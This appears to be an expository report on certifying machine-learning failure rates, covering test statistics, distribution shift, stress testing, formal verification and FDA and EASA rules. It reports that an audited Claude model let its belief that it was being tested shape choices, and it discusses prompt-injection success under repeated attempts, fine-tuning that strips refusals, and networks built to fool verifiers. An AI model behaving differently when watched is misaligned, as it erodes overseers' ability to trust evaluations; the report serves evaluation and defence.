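Test inputs can easily fail to be independent when somebody writes them by hand or generates them from templates. Suppose a test set contains 300 questions, each reworded ten times. If the model always passes or fails all ten versions of a question together, the 3,000 tests count as only 300 independent ones, and the limit is 1% instead of 0.1%.

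The equation also assumes that the tester recognises every failure. If an automatic judge catches only a share $s$ of them, the limit on the true failure rate is $U/s$. For example, if the judge catches 80% of failures, a limit of 0.1% becomes 0.125%. The tester has to estimate $s$ from human-labelled failures, and that estimate has its own uncertainty.

### Choosing a checkpoint and reusing the test set

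Suppose a developer tests 20 checkpoints on the same 2,995 inputs and releases one that had no failures. If each checkpoint really fails on 0.1% of inputs and they fail independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. If they all fail on the same inputs, the chance is still 5%, because they pass or fail together. The developer usually doesn't know which case applies, but the earlier correction for several candidates, called a union bound, covers both:

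$$(1-0.001)^n\le\frac{0.05}{20}$$

This requires 5,989 tests without a failure, only twice as many as for a single checkpoint. The developer could instead choose a checkpoint using other data and certify only that one, which again takes 2,995 fresh tests.

Different prompts, temperatures and filter settings also count as candidates. The exception is a single threshold that makes a system steadily more cautious, such as the risk score at which a filter blocks an answer. Hulsman describes *upper confidence bound calibration* for this case. The developer starts from the most cautious setting and relaxes it for as long as the upper limit on the failure rate stays acceptable. This needs no correction for the number of settings, because the true failure rate can only rise as the developer relaxes the threshold.

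A union bound stops being practical once the developer sees which inputs the model failed on. If a chatbot fails on 1% of prompts, a test on 2,995 prompts will find about 30 failures. The developer could then add a filter that blocks exactly those 30 prompts. The chatbot would have no failures on the same test set and would appear to qualify for a 0.1% certificate, although it would still fail on about 1% of new prompts. Retraining on the 30 failures might also fix failures on similar prompts, but the developer could no longer use the old test set to check.

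It helps if the tester reports only "pass" or "fail". If the developer then submits new versions until one passes, the number of versions submitted can serve as the number of candidates. With a limit of 100 submissions, set in advance, certification would take 7,598 tests without a failure.

The more reliable remedy is to use fresh data for each attempt, but the chance of passing a bad model still grows with the number of attempts. A developer who tests 20 bad models on 20 separate test sets, with a 5% chance of passing each model, has a 64% chance of passing at least one. One solution is to allow a 2.5% chance of error on the first attempt, 1.25% on the second, and half as much each time after that, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The first attempt then takes 3,688 tests, and each later attempt takes about 693 more than the one before.

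The refusal results for Grok 4.20 show how much these details affect how to interpret a published figure. xAI gave the model several thousand harmful requests and reports a violation rate of 0.00. If there were 3,000 requests, up to 14 failures would still round to 0.00, and 14 failures give an upper limit of about 0.7%, compared with 0.1% for zero failures. xAI had already used this set of requests for Grok 4, and it evaluated the new model's safety throughout training. If results on the same requests influenced the training or the choice of checkpoint, even 0.7% would be too low.

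### When the inputs in use are different

A certificate for October's X-rays may not hold in January. Let $P$ be the distribution of test inputs and $Q$ the distribution in use. Suppose that no input is more than $w$ times as likely in use as in testing, and that the same input has the same correct answer in both. Then

$$R_Q(f)=\sum_x Q(x)\,\text{fail}(x)\le\sum_x w\,P(x)\,\text{fail}(x)=w\,R_P(f)$$

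where $\text{fail}(x)$ is the probability that the model fails on $x$. With $w=50$, a certified rate of 0.1% becomes 5%.

The worst case can happen. Suppose a model misreads every X-ray of a child under two and no others, and these children make up 0.1% of the test set. The clinics then open a children's ward, and children under two become 5% of the patients. The failure rate rises from 0.1% to 5%, the most the bound allows. If the model's failures had been unrelated to age, the rate would barely have changed, but the clinics can't tell from the original test which kind of model they have.

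To guarantee a failure rate below 0.1% after such a change without knowing more about it, the developer would have to show a rate below 0.002% on the original distribution, which takes nearly 150,000 tests without a failure. If the developer knows the new mix of patients, 2,995 new test inputs drawn from that mix are enough.

In practice, $w$ is hard to know. A clinic can compare patients' ages and the models of its machines, but nobody can list the probability of every possible image or conversation. Calculating $w$ from age groups assumes that the mix of patients within each group has stayed the same.

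For inputs that were absent from testing, $w$ is infinite and there is no bound. The best a developer can do is to limit how often they occur. If they make up a share $q$ of inputs in use and the ratio is at most $w$ for all others, then

$$R_Q(f)\le w\,R_P(f)+q$$

Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users write in a language that the tester left out, and $w=2$ for everyone else. A certified rate of 0.1% then becomes 2.2%, and nearly all of that comes from the missing language.

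Some language models may treat a test as a different kind of input from real use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators used interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal activity, and an AI judge scored what they found. In 43% of transcripts, the judge concluded that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour, so readers don't know whether failure rates are higher or lower in real use than in tests.

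If every test prompt contains some sign that it is a test and no real prompt does, the two distributions don't overlap and the bound guarantees nothing about real prompts. Using real requests as test inputs makes this less likely. OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, and GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation used eighteen times as many inputs as a basic 0.1% certificate needs, although the staff's tasks may differ from customers' tasks.

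An attacker can choose inputs that are extremely rare in ordinary traffic, so no useful $w$ covers deliberate attacks. Attackers can also try repeatedly. In OpenAI's tests of malicious instructions hidden in material that the model reads, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks on average. If each of 500 independent attempts had a 0.21% chance of succeeding, an attacker would have a 65% chance of getting through at least once. In its tests with attackers that adapt over several turns, OpenAI therefore counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt within a given budget.

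### Choosing stress tests

Because the certificate can't cover inputs that were missing or very rare in testing, the developer should run separate stress tests on the ones that matter most. Good candidates are inputs that will become more common after release, groups of people who are rare in the test data, and situations where one failure would do a lot of harm. Inputs that earlier models got wrong are also worth testing, as are inputs edited to expose a suspected shortcut, such as photographs of skin with the surgical ink removed.

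If the developer can sample these inputs at random from a stated source, each stress test gets its own binomial certificate. For ten certificates of a 1% failure limit to all hold with 95% confidence, each needs 528 sampled inputs without a failure, compared with 299 for a single certificate.

Many stress tests aren't random samples of ordinary use, which limits what can be inferred from their failure rates. OpenAI built one of its main benchmarks around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that error rates on it aren't representative of ordinary traffic. Such a set can show that a problem remains, but it can exaggerate a new model's improvement over older ones, because the prompts were selected for the older models' failures.

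Stress tests also stop being informative if the developer has trained on the same kind of attack. OpenAI uses automated attackers to generate training examples for its models. For a fixed set of jailbreak tests, it took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to generate training data. A model that resists only the attacker used in training has probably learned the patterns in that attacker's prompts.

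Each stress test has to be run on the checkpoint that the developer will release, because equally accurate models from different training runs can differ widely on unusual inputs. Another model's failures can help testers choose which tests to run, but its pass rate can't be used to certify the released model.

A model can pass every stress test and still fail in situations that nobody thought to test. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

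### What voids a certificate

Retraining voids the certificate, even with the same data and seed, and even if a regulator has approved the retraining plan in advance. In *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (2022), Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues fixed every seed and trained ten copies of a small image classifier on each of three types of graphics processor, so that only rounding differed between runs. The standard deviation of accuracy between copies was still 0.16 to 0.31 points, depending on the processor, and accuracy on individual classes varied considerably more. Keeping a copy of the certified weights takes far less computation than making training repeatable. Software can force the calculations into the same order, but in the worst case Zhuang and colleagues found, this added 746% to the training time.

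Fine-tuning also voids the certificate, even when the new examples are harmless. Fraser and colleagues report that Lermen and Rogers-Smith fine-tuned several chatbots on harmful examples. The original models refused every unsafe instruction, but the fine-tuned ones refused only about 1%. Harmless examples usually do less damage, but the amount is hard to predict. A model that Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned on its own answers was much less harmful than one fine-tuned on answers written by people. In one case it was even safer than the original after one pass through the data, though further training reversed this. A company that fine-tunes a certified model therefore has to test the new model, because it can't apply a standard correction to the old figure.

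Compression also changes the weights. Developers often store each weight in fewer bits so that a model can run on cheaper hardware. Fraser and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Kumar and colleagues that suggest models with two bits per weight are more vulnerable to unsafe requests than models with four or eight.

The same weights can produce different outputs on another processor or with new software because rounding differs. A tiny difference can change which word a chatbot assigns the highest probability, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that word. This can also happen when a provider changes how many users' requests it processes together.

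For compression and new hardware, the developer may be able to extend the old certificate without labelling any more data. Let $D$ be the share of inputs on which the old and new systems give different outputs. The new system can fail where the old one succeeded only if their outputs differ, so

$$R(\text{new})\le R(\text{old})+D$$

Suppose the two systems agree on all of 2,995 fresh X-rays. Then $D$ is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, and the new system's failure rate is below 0.2% with 90% confidence, since either certificate could be wrong. No doctor has to read the new X-rays, because the comparison doesn't use the correct answers. The comparison works well for a classifier with a few possible outputs, but two chatbots will rarely give word-for-word identical answers, so a chatbot developer would normally have to repeat the full test.

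Changes to the system prompt, filters, tools or sampling settings also require a new test, unless the developer can show that they don't affect the output. A change in the inputs requires one too, unless there is a known limit on $w$.

### Which snapshot developers test

Developers keep training a model while they evaluate it, so some published results may describe weights that no customer ever uses. In its 2026 system card for Grok 4.20, xAI states that its results are for the final deployed checkpoint unless otherwise noted. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 likewise reports results from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise.

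Outside testers often evaluated a different checkpoint from the one released. xAI gave them an early snapshot of Grok 4.20, which they used to test refusals and to look for deception and scheming. Anthropic gave outside evaluators various iterations of its model, including versions without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Those versions are useful for measuring the model's capabilities, but a failure rate measured on them doesn't apply to the released model. Readers who trust outside testers more than the developer may therefore find that the most independent evidence is about a checkpoint that wasn't released.

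In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it first released, and may differ from the figures it published at the time. The company also runs its main safety evaluations without the filters and other safeguards used in ChatGPT. This is sensible for studying the model itself, but certifying the complete product would require tests with the safeguards on.

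Developers sometimes argue that a late change to a model is too small to invalidate earlier tests. The *Scope of testing* section of OpenAI's 2024 system card for its o1 models lists evaluations on both a near-final checkpoint and a December release. The later training had improved instruction following and answer formatting, and OpenAI judged that the earlier frontier tests still applied. That may well have been right, but it was a judgement about the training, not a measured limit on how much the model's behaviour had changed.

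Outside testers can avoid relying on such a judgement by keeping their prompts secret and running them again on the released checkpoint. The prompts still count as fresh data if the developer never saw them or the detailed results, and rerunning a few thousand prompts takes far less work than writing and checking new ones. The testers can then publish the hash of the weights with their results, so that customers can check which model was tested.

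## Formal proofs about one network and about every network training could produce

A formal proof can show that a model doesn't fail on any input in a small region, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how likely each input is or who chooses it. Successful tests, however many, can't rule out that an attacker will find a rare input on which the model fails.

### Local robustness

A classifier $f$ is *locally robust* at an input $x$ if no small change to $x$ changes the predicted class:

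$$\text{for all } x' \text{ with } \max_j|x'_j-x_j|\le\varepsilon:\quad f(x')=f(x)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a distance, not a failure rate. For a photograph, every pixel may change by up to $\varepsilon$ at the same time. The proof depends on the exact value of every weight, so it holds only for this network.

A robust prediction can still be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that an image an attacker has already altered can be locally robust with the wrong label. A classifier that gives every input the same label is useless, even though it is robust everywhere. Researchers therefore often report *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and for which they can prove robustness.

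Applying that share to new images requires probability. If a verifier proves robustness at 54 of 100 randomly drawn images, the binomial calculation from the previous section gives 95% confidence that it would succeed on at least 45% of new images from the same source. The proofs themselves cover only inputs near those 54 images.

### Bounding and branching

A *verifier* is a program that looks for such proofs. It usually starts with a quick search for a counterexample, because a single one rules out a proof. If it finds none, it calculates how small the predicted class's lead over each other class could become within the region. The network is robust there if every lead stays above zero.

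Many networks are built from neurons that compute $\text{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. Suppose a toy network has one input $x$ between −1 and 1, and the predicted class leads its only rival by

$$1.5-\text{ReLU}(x)-\text{ReLU}(-x)$$

Each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so the lead is at least $1.5-1-1=-0.5$. This bound is too low to prove robustness because it allows both ReLUs to be 1 at once, which is impossible. The verifier can *branch* by treating $x\ge0$ and $x\le0$ as separate cases. In each case one ReLU is zero, so the lead is at least $1.5-1=0.5$, which proves robustness for the whole region.

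Better bounds reduce the need for branching. The verifier α,β-CROWN encloses each ReLU between straight lines. In the toy network, $\text{ReLU}(x)\le(1+x)/2$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x)\le(1-x)/2$. These upper bounds add up to 1, which proves a lead of at least 0.5 without branching. In larger networks, the verifier adjusts the lines to get the tightest bound it can. It then branches where the bound is still too loose, and uses the extra information from each branch to tighten the bounds further.

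Each split can double the number of cases, so verifiers need a time limit and may return "undecided" instead of a proof or a counterexample. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN came first of 13 tools. It produced 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples on the 3,373 problems in the main track, leaving about 6% unresolved. Most of the networks had at most a few million weights, and the largest had 138 million, far fewer than a modern chatbot has.

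A network may be robust on an input that the verifier leaves undecided. For one competition benchmark, Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method meant to make them provably robust. Given 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 images. One of the classifiers had a certified accuracy of 60.3%, with another 14.3% of images undecided. Its true accuracy under the worst allowed change could therefore be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%.

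### How much the seed changes what a verifier can prove

In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Minh Le and Phuong Cao trained ten small networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and changed only the seed. They ran α,β-CROWN on each of the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image. They repeated the experiment on the task of detecting frost in pictures of the surface of Mars.

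The standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was 0.057 percentage points on MNIST and 0.198 on the Mars pictures. The share of images with a robustness proof varied far more. The last column of the table shows whether the networks with more proofs on the first 50 images also had more on the other 50.

| Images | Allowed change per pixel | Average share proved robust | Standard deviation between seeds | Correlation between the two halves |
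| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.989 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.986 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.966 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.834 |
| Mars | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 points | 0.416 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.311 |
| Mars | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 points | 0.455 |
| Mars | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 points | 0.576 |
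| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.733 |

These correlations come from the paper's results table, where the lowest values are 96.6% for MNIST and 31.1% for Mars. The paper's discussion of earlier work gives 96.3% and 45.5% instead.

The MNIST spread is too large to be luck in the choice of test images. If all ten networks were equally robust overall, luck on 100 images could produce a standard deviation of at most about 5 points. But the experiment's design partly explains why the share of images with proofs varies so much more than accuracy. Le and Cao stopped each MNIST run when its test accuracy reached 99.4%, which kept the accuracies close together. They also tested input changes of sizes at which the share with proofs drops quickly. The average share falls from 82% to 22% as the allowed change grows from 0.006 to 0.008, so a network that tolerates changes 0.001 larger than another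 can easily have a share 30 points higher. The full spread still matters to a customer who needs robustness to changes of exactly 0.007.

Some of the spread may also come from the verifier. The study counts only proofs, so an image without a proof may have a counterexample, or the verifier may have needed more than five minutes. One seed's network could be easier to analyse than another's without being more robust. Reporting counterexamples and undecided images separately would show how much this matters.

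In the Mars results, the standard deviation for the five smaller changes was 4.9 to 6.3 points, and chance alone could produce one of 4.2 to 5.0. Only the standard deviation at the largest change, 11.8 points, is clearly larger than chance would explain. Jordan's method of removing test-set noise would give a better estimate, but it needs each network's result on each image.

### Picking the seed with the most proofs

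A developer could train ten networks with different seeds and deploy the one with the most proofs. Le and Cao object that this treats the seed as a setting to tune on the test data, and that a large gain from changing the seed gives little reason to think the network has learned anything general. They also warn that a seed that does well on the test images may not do as well on new ones.

This is a good objection to comparisons between training methods. They found 11 papers that reported gains in certified robustness of 2 to 10 points without confidence intervals, and differences between seeds could be that large. However, they trained their own networks with ordinary methods, so the spread between seeds may be different for methods designed to produce provable robustness.

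The objection is weaker when a developer wants to certify one network. A proof that no small change to image 17 alters that network's prediction holds however many networks the developer trained. The proof has no $\delta$, so it doesn't need the correction that a test bound needs when the developer chooses among several checkpoints.

Selecting the best network does bias the share of images with a proof. The advantage it keeps from one half of the images to the other depends on the correlation between the halves. On MNIST, a network 10 points above average on one half should be nearly 10 points above average on the other, so choosing the best seed works well. On the Mars pictures with a change of 0.0006, the correlation is 0.311, so the expected advantage shrinks to about 3 points. That figure is very uncertain because, with only ten networks, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from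 about −0.40 to 0.79. In either case, the developer can run the verifier on fresh images and report the share proved there.

### When a verifier is wrong

A verifier is *sound* if every property it certifies is true, and *complete* if it can certify every true property. An incomplete verifier leaves more inputs undecided, but an unsound one can certify a property that the network violates.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests for unsound verifiers using 26 small networks trained to have 206 planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks don't find. On one network, the verifiers α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both reported proofs of robustness at all nine inputs with a planted counterexample nearby. Both calculated bounds with the same software library, which handled one type of layer incorrectly, a bug its developers have since fixed. The verifiers' agreement was therefore weak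 evidence of robustness, since both could fail on the same input, as even separately written programs can.

Such errors still occurred in the 2026 competition, where Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN. The runner-up, vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that rounding errors can invalidate a verifier's guarantee.

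Even a verifier that allows for its own rounding errors analyses the network as a formula with exact numbers. The customer runs a version that rounds, so the proof may not hold for it. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order or precision of the additions and change their predictions in a particular computing environment. All the verifiers they tested missed this. A buyer who doesn't trust the supplier therefore can't rely on a proof about the exact formula. An honest developer's network is unlikely to contain such a mechanism, and rounding should then matter mainly where the predicted class scores only slightly higher than another.

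The competition's organisers eventually want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check. Such checks would catch bugs in the verifier, but not differences between the formula and the deployed software. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit, as one way to address those differences.

### Bounding every network that altered data could produce

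The same kind of calculation can cover training. Instead of asking what happens on average when the training data changes, a developer can ask for the worst case over a stated set of changes. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, calculate a region $\Theta$ of possible weights such that

$$M(\tilde D)\in\Theta\quad\text{for every allowed data set }\tilde D$$

where $M$ is the training procedure. The allowed data sets can be those that remain after removing up to $n$ examples from the original, or those with up to $n$ examples slightly altered or completely replaced. Complete replacement requires a limit on how strongly any one example can affect a training step.

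Suppose a program learns a cut-off $\theta$ from four people's measurements, 2, 4, 4 and 6, and flags any later measurement above it. Training starts at $\theta=0$. Each step subtracts half the average of $\theta-y$ over the four measurements $y$, which moves $\theta$ halfway to their average, 4. The first step moves $\theta$ to 2, and the second moves it to 3. Suppose also that one person may withdraw their measurement before training.

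1. Without the 2, the average is 4.67 and the first step ends at 2.33. Without the 6, the average is 3.33 and the step ends at 1.67. So $\theta$ lies between 1.67 and 2.33.
2. For every $\theta$ in this range and every possible withdrawal, the average of $\theta-y$ lies between −3 and −1. The second step therefore adds between 0.5 and 1.5, and $\theta$ ends up between 2.17 and 3.83.

A measurement of 4 is above this whole range, so the program flags it no matter who withdraws. The true range is only 2.5 to 3.5, so the program would also flag 3.7 in every case, but these bounds are too loose to prove it.

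The bounds are too wide because they combine the smallest $\theta$ with the smallest step, although a small $\theta$ leads to a larger step. This error builds up, and after ten steps the calculated range would be about 76 wide, compared with a true width of 1.33. Sosnin and colleagues similarly found that they often needed large batches or short training to get useful guarantees.

Describing the whole of training as one optimization problem can avoid most of this error, but it takes much longer. For a model with ten parameters and 128 training examples, one of which might have the wrong label, the simple method took about two seconds and gave ranges with a total width of 340. The exact method took 54 minutes and reduced the total width to 15. Retraining with every possible wrong label showed that each parameter did reach both ends of its exact range.

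For larger models they used the simple method, often on just the last layers. In one experiment, they retrained the final layer of a small network that reads retinal scans, using batches of 6,000 images. Half of each batch showed a condition absent from the earlier training data. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until about 600 labels per batch could be wrong. The guarantee applies only to the retraining, so it doesn't cover tampering with the data used to train the earlier layers.

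An older method by Levine and Feizi gave stronger guarantees than Abstract Gradient Training against wrong labels on MNIST. It trains many networks on separate parts of the data and takes a vote among their predictions, so changing one training example can affect only one vote. But it used 3,000 networks and took about 20 hours, while Abstract Gradient Training took a few seconds.

The guarantees don't cover different seeds, because Sosnin and colleagues assume the same starting weights, order of examples and settings for every data set. They note that relaxing these assumptions is possible but would take more computation and loosen the bounds. Their theorems also describe exact arithmetic, so they don't cover the rounding differences that can make two runs with the same seed diverge.

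Within these limits, the method can show things that black-box tests can't, because it uses the details of the training procedure. For example, a hospital could show that a particular diagnosis would stay the same whichever ten patients it left out of retraining. But the proof covers only small changes to one data set. Next month's training data may differ in nearly every example, so the hospital can't use the proof to bound its procedure risk.

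## Choosing whether to certify the model, the procedure or both

A hospital that buys one X-ray classifier and plans to run it unchanged for five years has little use for a procedure risk, because it will never use the models that other training runs would have returned. A certificate for the frozen checkpoint covers the exact model the hospital uses. It requires a few hundred or a few thousand labelled test inputs and stays valid as long as the system and the mix of inputs stay the same.

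The labeling work adds up for a system that changes often. If the developer retrains every month, 2,995 fresh X-rays per release come to nearly 36,000 a year, and a doctor has to read every one. To have 95% confidence that the year's twelve certificates are all correct, the developer needs 5,478 X-rays a month, or about 66,000 a year.

Some developers can't test the released models because they never see them. Dietterich's mail program trains itself on each user's messages, and few users would label 299 more so that the company could certify their filter. The company can instead offer a guarantee about the procedure, such as the share of users who will get a filter that works. The same goes for a firm that sells training software for hospitals to run on their own records. This kind of guarantee requires dozens of training runs, or dozens of training sets if the data varies too. It applies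 only to customers whose data resembles the data the firm ran the procedure on.

An insurer may need either kind of guarantee. If it covers 1,000 hospitals that each trained their own model, its losses depend mainly on the average over training runs, but if they all use the same checkpoint, its losses depend on that checkpoint.

A customer who receives many models is more likely to get at least one bad one. If 5% of training runs produce a bad model, a hospital that installs a newly trained model every month has a 46% chance of getting at least one bad model in a year.

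### Combining a test with the record of other runs

Bayes' theorem combines a test of one model with what the developer knows about the procedure. Suppose a share $b$ of runs return a bad model, and a bad model has a chance $q$ of getting through the tests without a failure. If good models never fail, then

$$P(\text{bad}\mid\text{no failures})=\frac{bq}{bq+1-b}$$

Suppose 5% of runs are bad, and a bad model fails on 1% of test inputs. The probability that a bad model passes 300 independent tests is $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9%. Passing all 300 therefore lowers a model's chance of being bad from 5% to about 0.26%. If the fraction of bad runs were unknown, the same result would give a 95% upper confidence limit of 1% on the model's failure rate, but no probability that the model is bad.

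The tests can't detect bad behaviour that appears only on inputs outside the test set, such as X-rays from a machine the hospital hasn't bought yet. A bad model then passes as easily as a good one, so $q=1$ and the chance that the model is bad stays at 5% after 300 tests or 300,000.

Real procedures may produce both kinds of bad model. If the tests can reveal the fault in only half of the bad runs, 300 clean tests reduce the chance that the model is bad from 5% to 2.7%. Further tests of the same kind cannot bring it below 2.6%.

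The calculation also depends on how often good models fail. If they never fail, a single failure proves that a model is bad. If they fail on 0.1% of inputs, a model with one failure in 300 tests has only a 3.4% chance of being bad. This is lower than the original 5% because a bad model would typically have failed about three times.

### Where the 5% could come from

The 5% is the weakest part of this example. A developer can estimate it by training more models with new seeds and counting the bad ones, but a few runs give little evidence. Suppose a developer trains five models and finds nothing wrong with any of them. If every possible share of bad runs seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next run is bad is now 14%. Getting this down to 5% would take 18 clean runs in total. Another common starting assumption, which favours shares near 0% and 100%, gives 8% after five clean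 runs. At 95% confidence, five clean runs are compatible with a share of bad runs as high as 45%.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on whether the tests can reveal the fault.

| Share of bad runs | Chance that this model is bad after 300 clean tests | After 1,000 clean tests | After any number of clean tests that can't reveal the fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.26% | 0.0002% | 5% |
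| 14% | 0.8% | 0.0007% | 14% |
| 45% | 3.9% | 0.0035% | 45% |

When a fault shows up on 1% of test inputs, a developer can make up for a poor estimate of $b$ by running a few hundred more tests. But if the tests can't reveal the fault, the developer's estimate of the probability that the model has it stays equal to the estimate of $b$, however many tests the model passes.

Extra seeds are also least useful in the second case. The developer can only count bad runs that they can recognise, and tests that miss a fault in the released model will also miss it in the other 18. If the developer has inputs that reveal the fault, it is usually best to test the released model on them directly.

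Evidence from other runs matters more when a direct test isn't practical. For example, it may take five years to find out whether a model's cancer predictions were right. A developer with a long record of earlier models could use the fraction that turned out badly as $b$, although the procedure will probably have changed since then. Records from other developers would help too, but Choi and colleagues found no failure rates in the documentation of the 300 models they examined.

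### Testing every release

A developer who doesn't know $b$ can make the test part of the procedure. After each training run, they test the model on 299 fresh inputs and release it only if it never fails. A model with a failure rate of 1% or more passes with probability at most 5%, so the chance that a run produces such a model and the developer releases it is also at most 5%, however often training goes wrong.

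Luo and Barber's limits on testing a procedure don't prevent a developer from testing each trained model and releasing only those that pass, because the developer no longer promises that training usually works. If training nearly always failed, very few models would pass. A firm that sells training software can include the test, so that each customer's model has to pass on that customer's own data.

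But the share of bad models among those released still depends on $b$. In the example with 300 tests, 0.26% of released models are bad if 5% of runs are bad, and 31% if 90% of runs are bad. Evidence about the procedure is therefore useful even if it only shows that most runs are good. With $b=5\%$, testing each release on 300 inputs cuts the hospital's chance of getting any bad models in a year from 46% to 3%. This takes about 3,600 labelled X-rays, plus another 300 each time a model fails and the developer has to try again.

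### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical software that changes after approval. Under its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), a manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* describing the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effect they might have. The FDA reviews the plan along with the original device, and the manufacturer then doesn't need a new submission for each change the plan covers.

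Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (December 2024), a plan covers a change only if the plan lists it and the manufacturer carries it out by the methods in the plan. A manufacturer that departs from those methods will probably need a new submission, even for a listed change. On testing, the guidance states, "Each modification should be linked to a specific performance evaluation activity". In FDA guidance, "should" marks a recommendation, but FDA expects manufacturers to follow a plan once it has authorised it.

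For each released model, the manufacturer has to carry out the evaluation in the plan, document the change and update the labelling as the plan specifies. FDA doesn't review the new model before its release, so protection against a bad training run depends mainly on the quality of the manufacturer's own test. A requirement of 90% accuracy on 100 old images would catch much less than a limit on failures in 3,000 fresh ones. FDA recommends that a device's public summary include the testing methods and performance requirements, and a hospital can look for them there before it buys.

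Plans can also cover local changes, where each clinic gets a version adapted to its own patients. A test of one clinic's version can't certify another's. Showing a failure rate below 1% at each of 50 clinics takes 14,950 labelled inputs, before any correction for making 50 claims at once. A manufacturer that can't collect that many has to rely on evidence about the procedure instead. FDA will also consider plans in which software makes the changes automatically, and suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on those changes.

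A series of acceptable updates could still make a device very different from the version FDA reviewed. When a manufacturer seeks approval by comparing a new device with one already on the market, it must use the older device as it was before any changes under that device's plan. An updated version can serve as the comparison only after FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

Congress gave FDA explicit authority over these plans in 2022. Other countries may also adopt them. Al-Faruque (2026), in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, reports that an international forum of medical-device regulators has finalised principles for the plans.

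### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants evidence about both the training procedure and the trained model. It published Issue 02 of its main guidance on machine learning, the *Concept Paper*, in March 2024. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 for comment, which adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems. EASA (2026) still described Issue 03 as a proposal in a paper for a conference that September.

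Issue 02 has a separate objective for each kind of stability. LM-11 calls for "an analysis on the stability of the learning algorithms", and LM-12 calls for a documented "verification of the stability of the trained model".

The learning algorithm is stable if small changes in training, such as replaced examples or wrong labels, have little effect on the result. EASA says applicants may also consider other sources of instability, including the random starting weights. The trained model is stable if small changes to its inputs, such as sensor noise, have little effect on its output. Applicants must check this across all the conditions in which the system is meant to operate, including unusual ones. In the grid of models and inputs, LM-11 compares rows, which are different trained models, while LM-12 compares neighbouring columns within one row, which are similar inputs to the same model.

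EASA doesn't say how many training runs the analysis needs, and it leaves applicants to define and document acceptable levels of stability. An analysis of three seeds would fit the wording of LM-11, but three good runs are compatible with up to 63% of runs being bad. A buyer who wants to rely on such an analysis should ask how many runs it covers.

EASA also asks applicants for a bound on the gap between a model's error in development and its error in operation. The probability in this bound is over possible training sets, as in a PAC bound. One of its examples is

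$$\text{gap}<\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2n/d)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a family of models can fit. With $d=100{,}000$ and a million examples, the bound is about 55 percentage points. Bringing it down to one point would take about 12 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks, and allows applicants to use a bound from a large, separate test set for now.

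Applicants must then check the bound against test data (objective LM-14). The result can expose a bad model, but it is weak evidence for a bound about training sets in general because it comes from only one training run.

For each model, the applicant has to measure performance on an independent test set and use the result in the aircraft's safety assessment. It also has to test the model in adverse conditions and check the effects of any later compression or conversion. If the developer changes the training because of a poor result, the old test set may no longer be valid. EASA doesn't currently accept systems that continue to learn in operation, so the model is frozen once deployed, which is the situation best suited to certifying the model itself.

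The learning algorithm matters as well, because knowledge of the data and the training may be the only evidence of how a model behaves in conditions that the test missed. EASA argues that a model's behaviour can't be separated from the data and learning process behind it. A binomial certificate does separate them, since it holds however the developer trained the model, but it covers only inputs like those in the test.

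### Averaging several runs

An *ensemble* runs several separately trained models on every input, then averages their outputs or takes a majority vote. For certification it counts as one model, so the developer has to freeze and test the whole ensemble rather than rely on separate certificates for its members. This takes as many tests as certifying a single network.

An ensemble can help with faults that no test would reveal. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 5% of runs return a model with a hidden fault and that no number of clean tests can reduce this figure. A majority vote of five independently trained models goes wrong on the affected inputs only if at least three of them have the fault, which has a probability of about 0.12%. With three models, the probability is about 0.7%.

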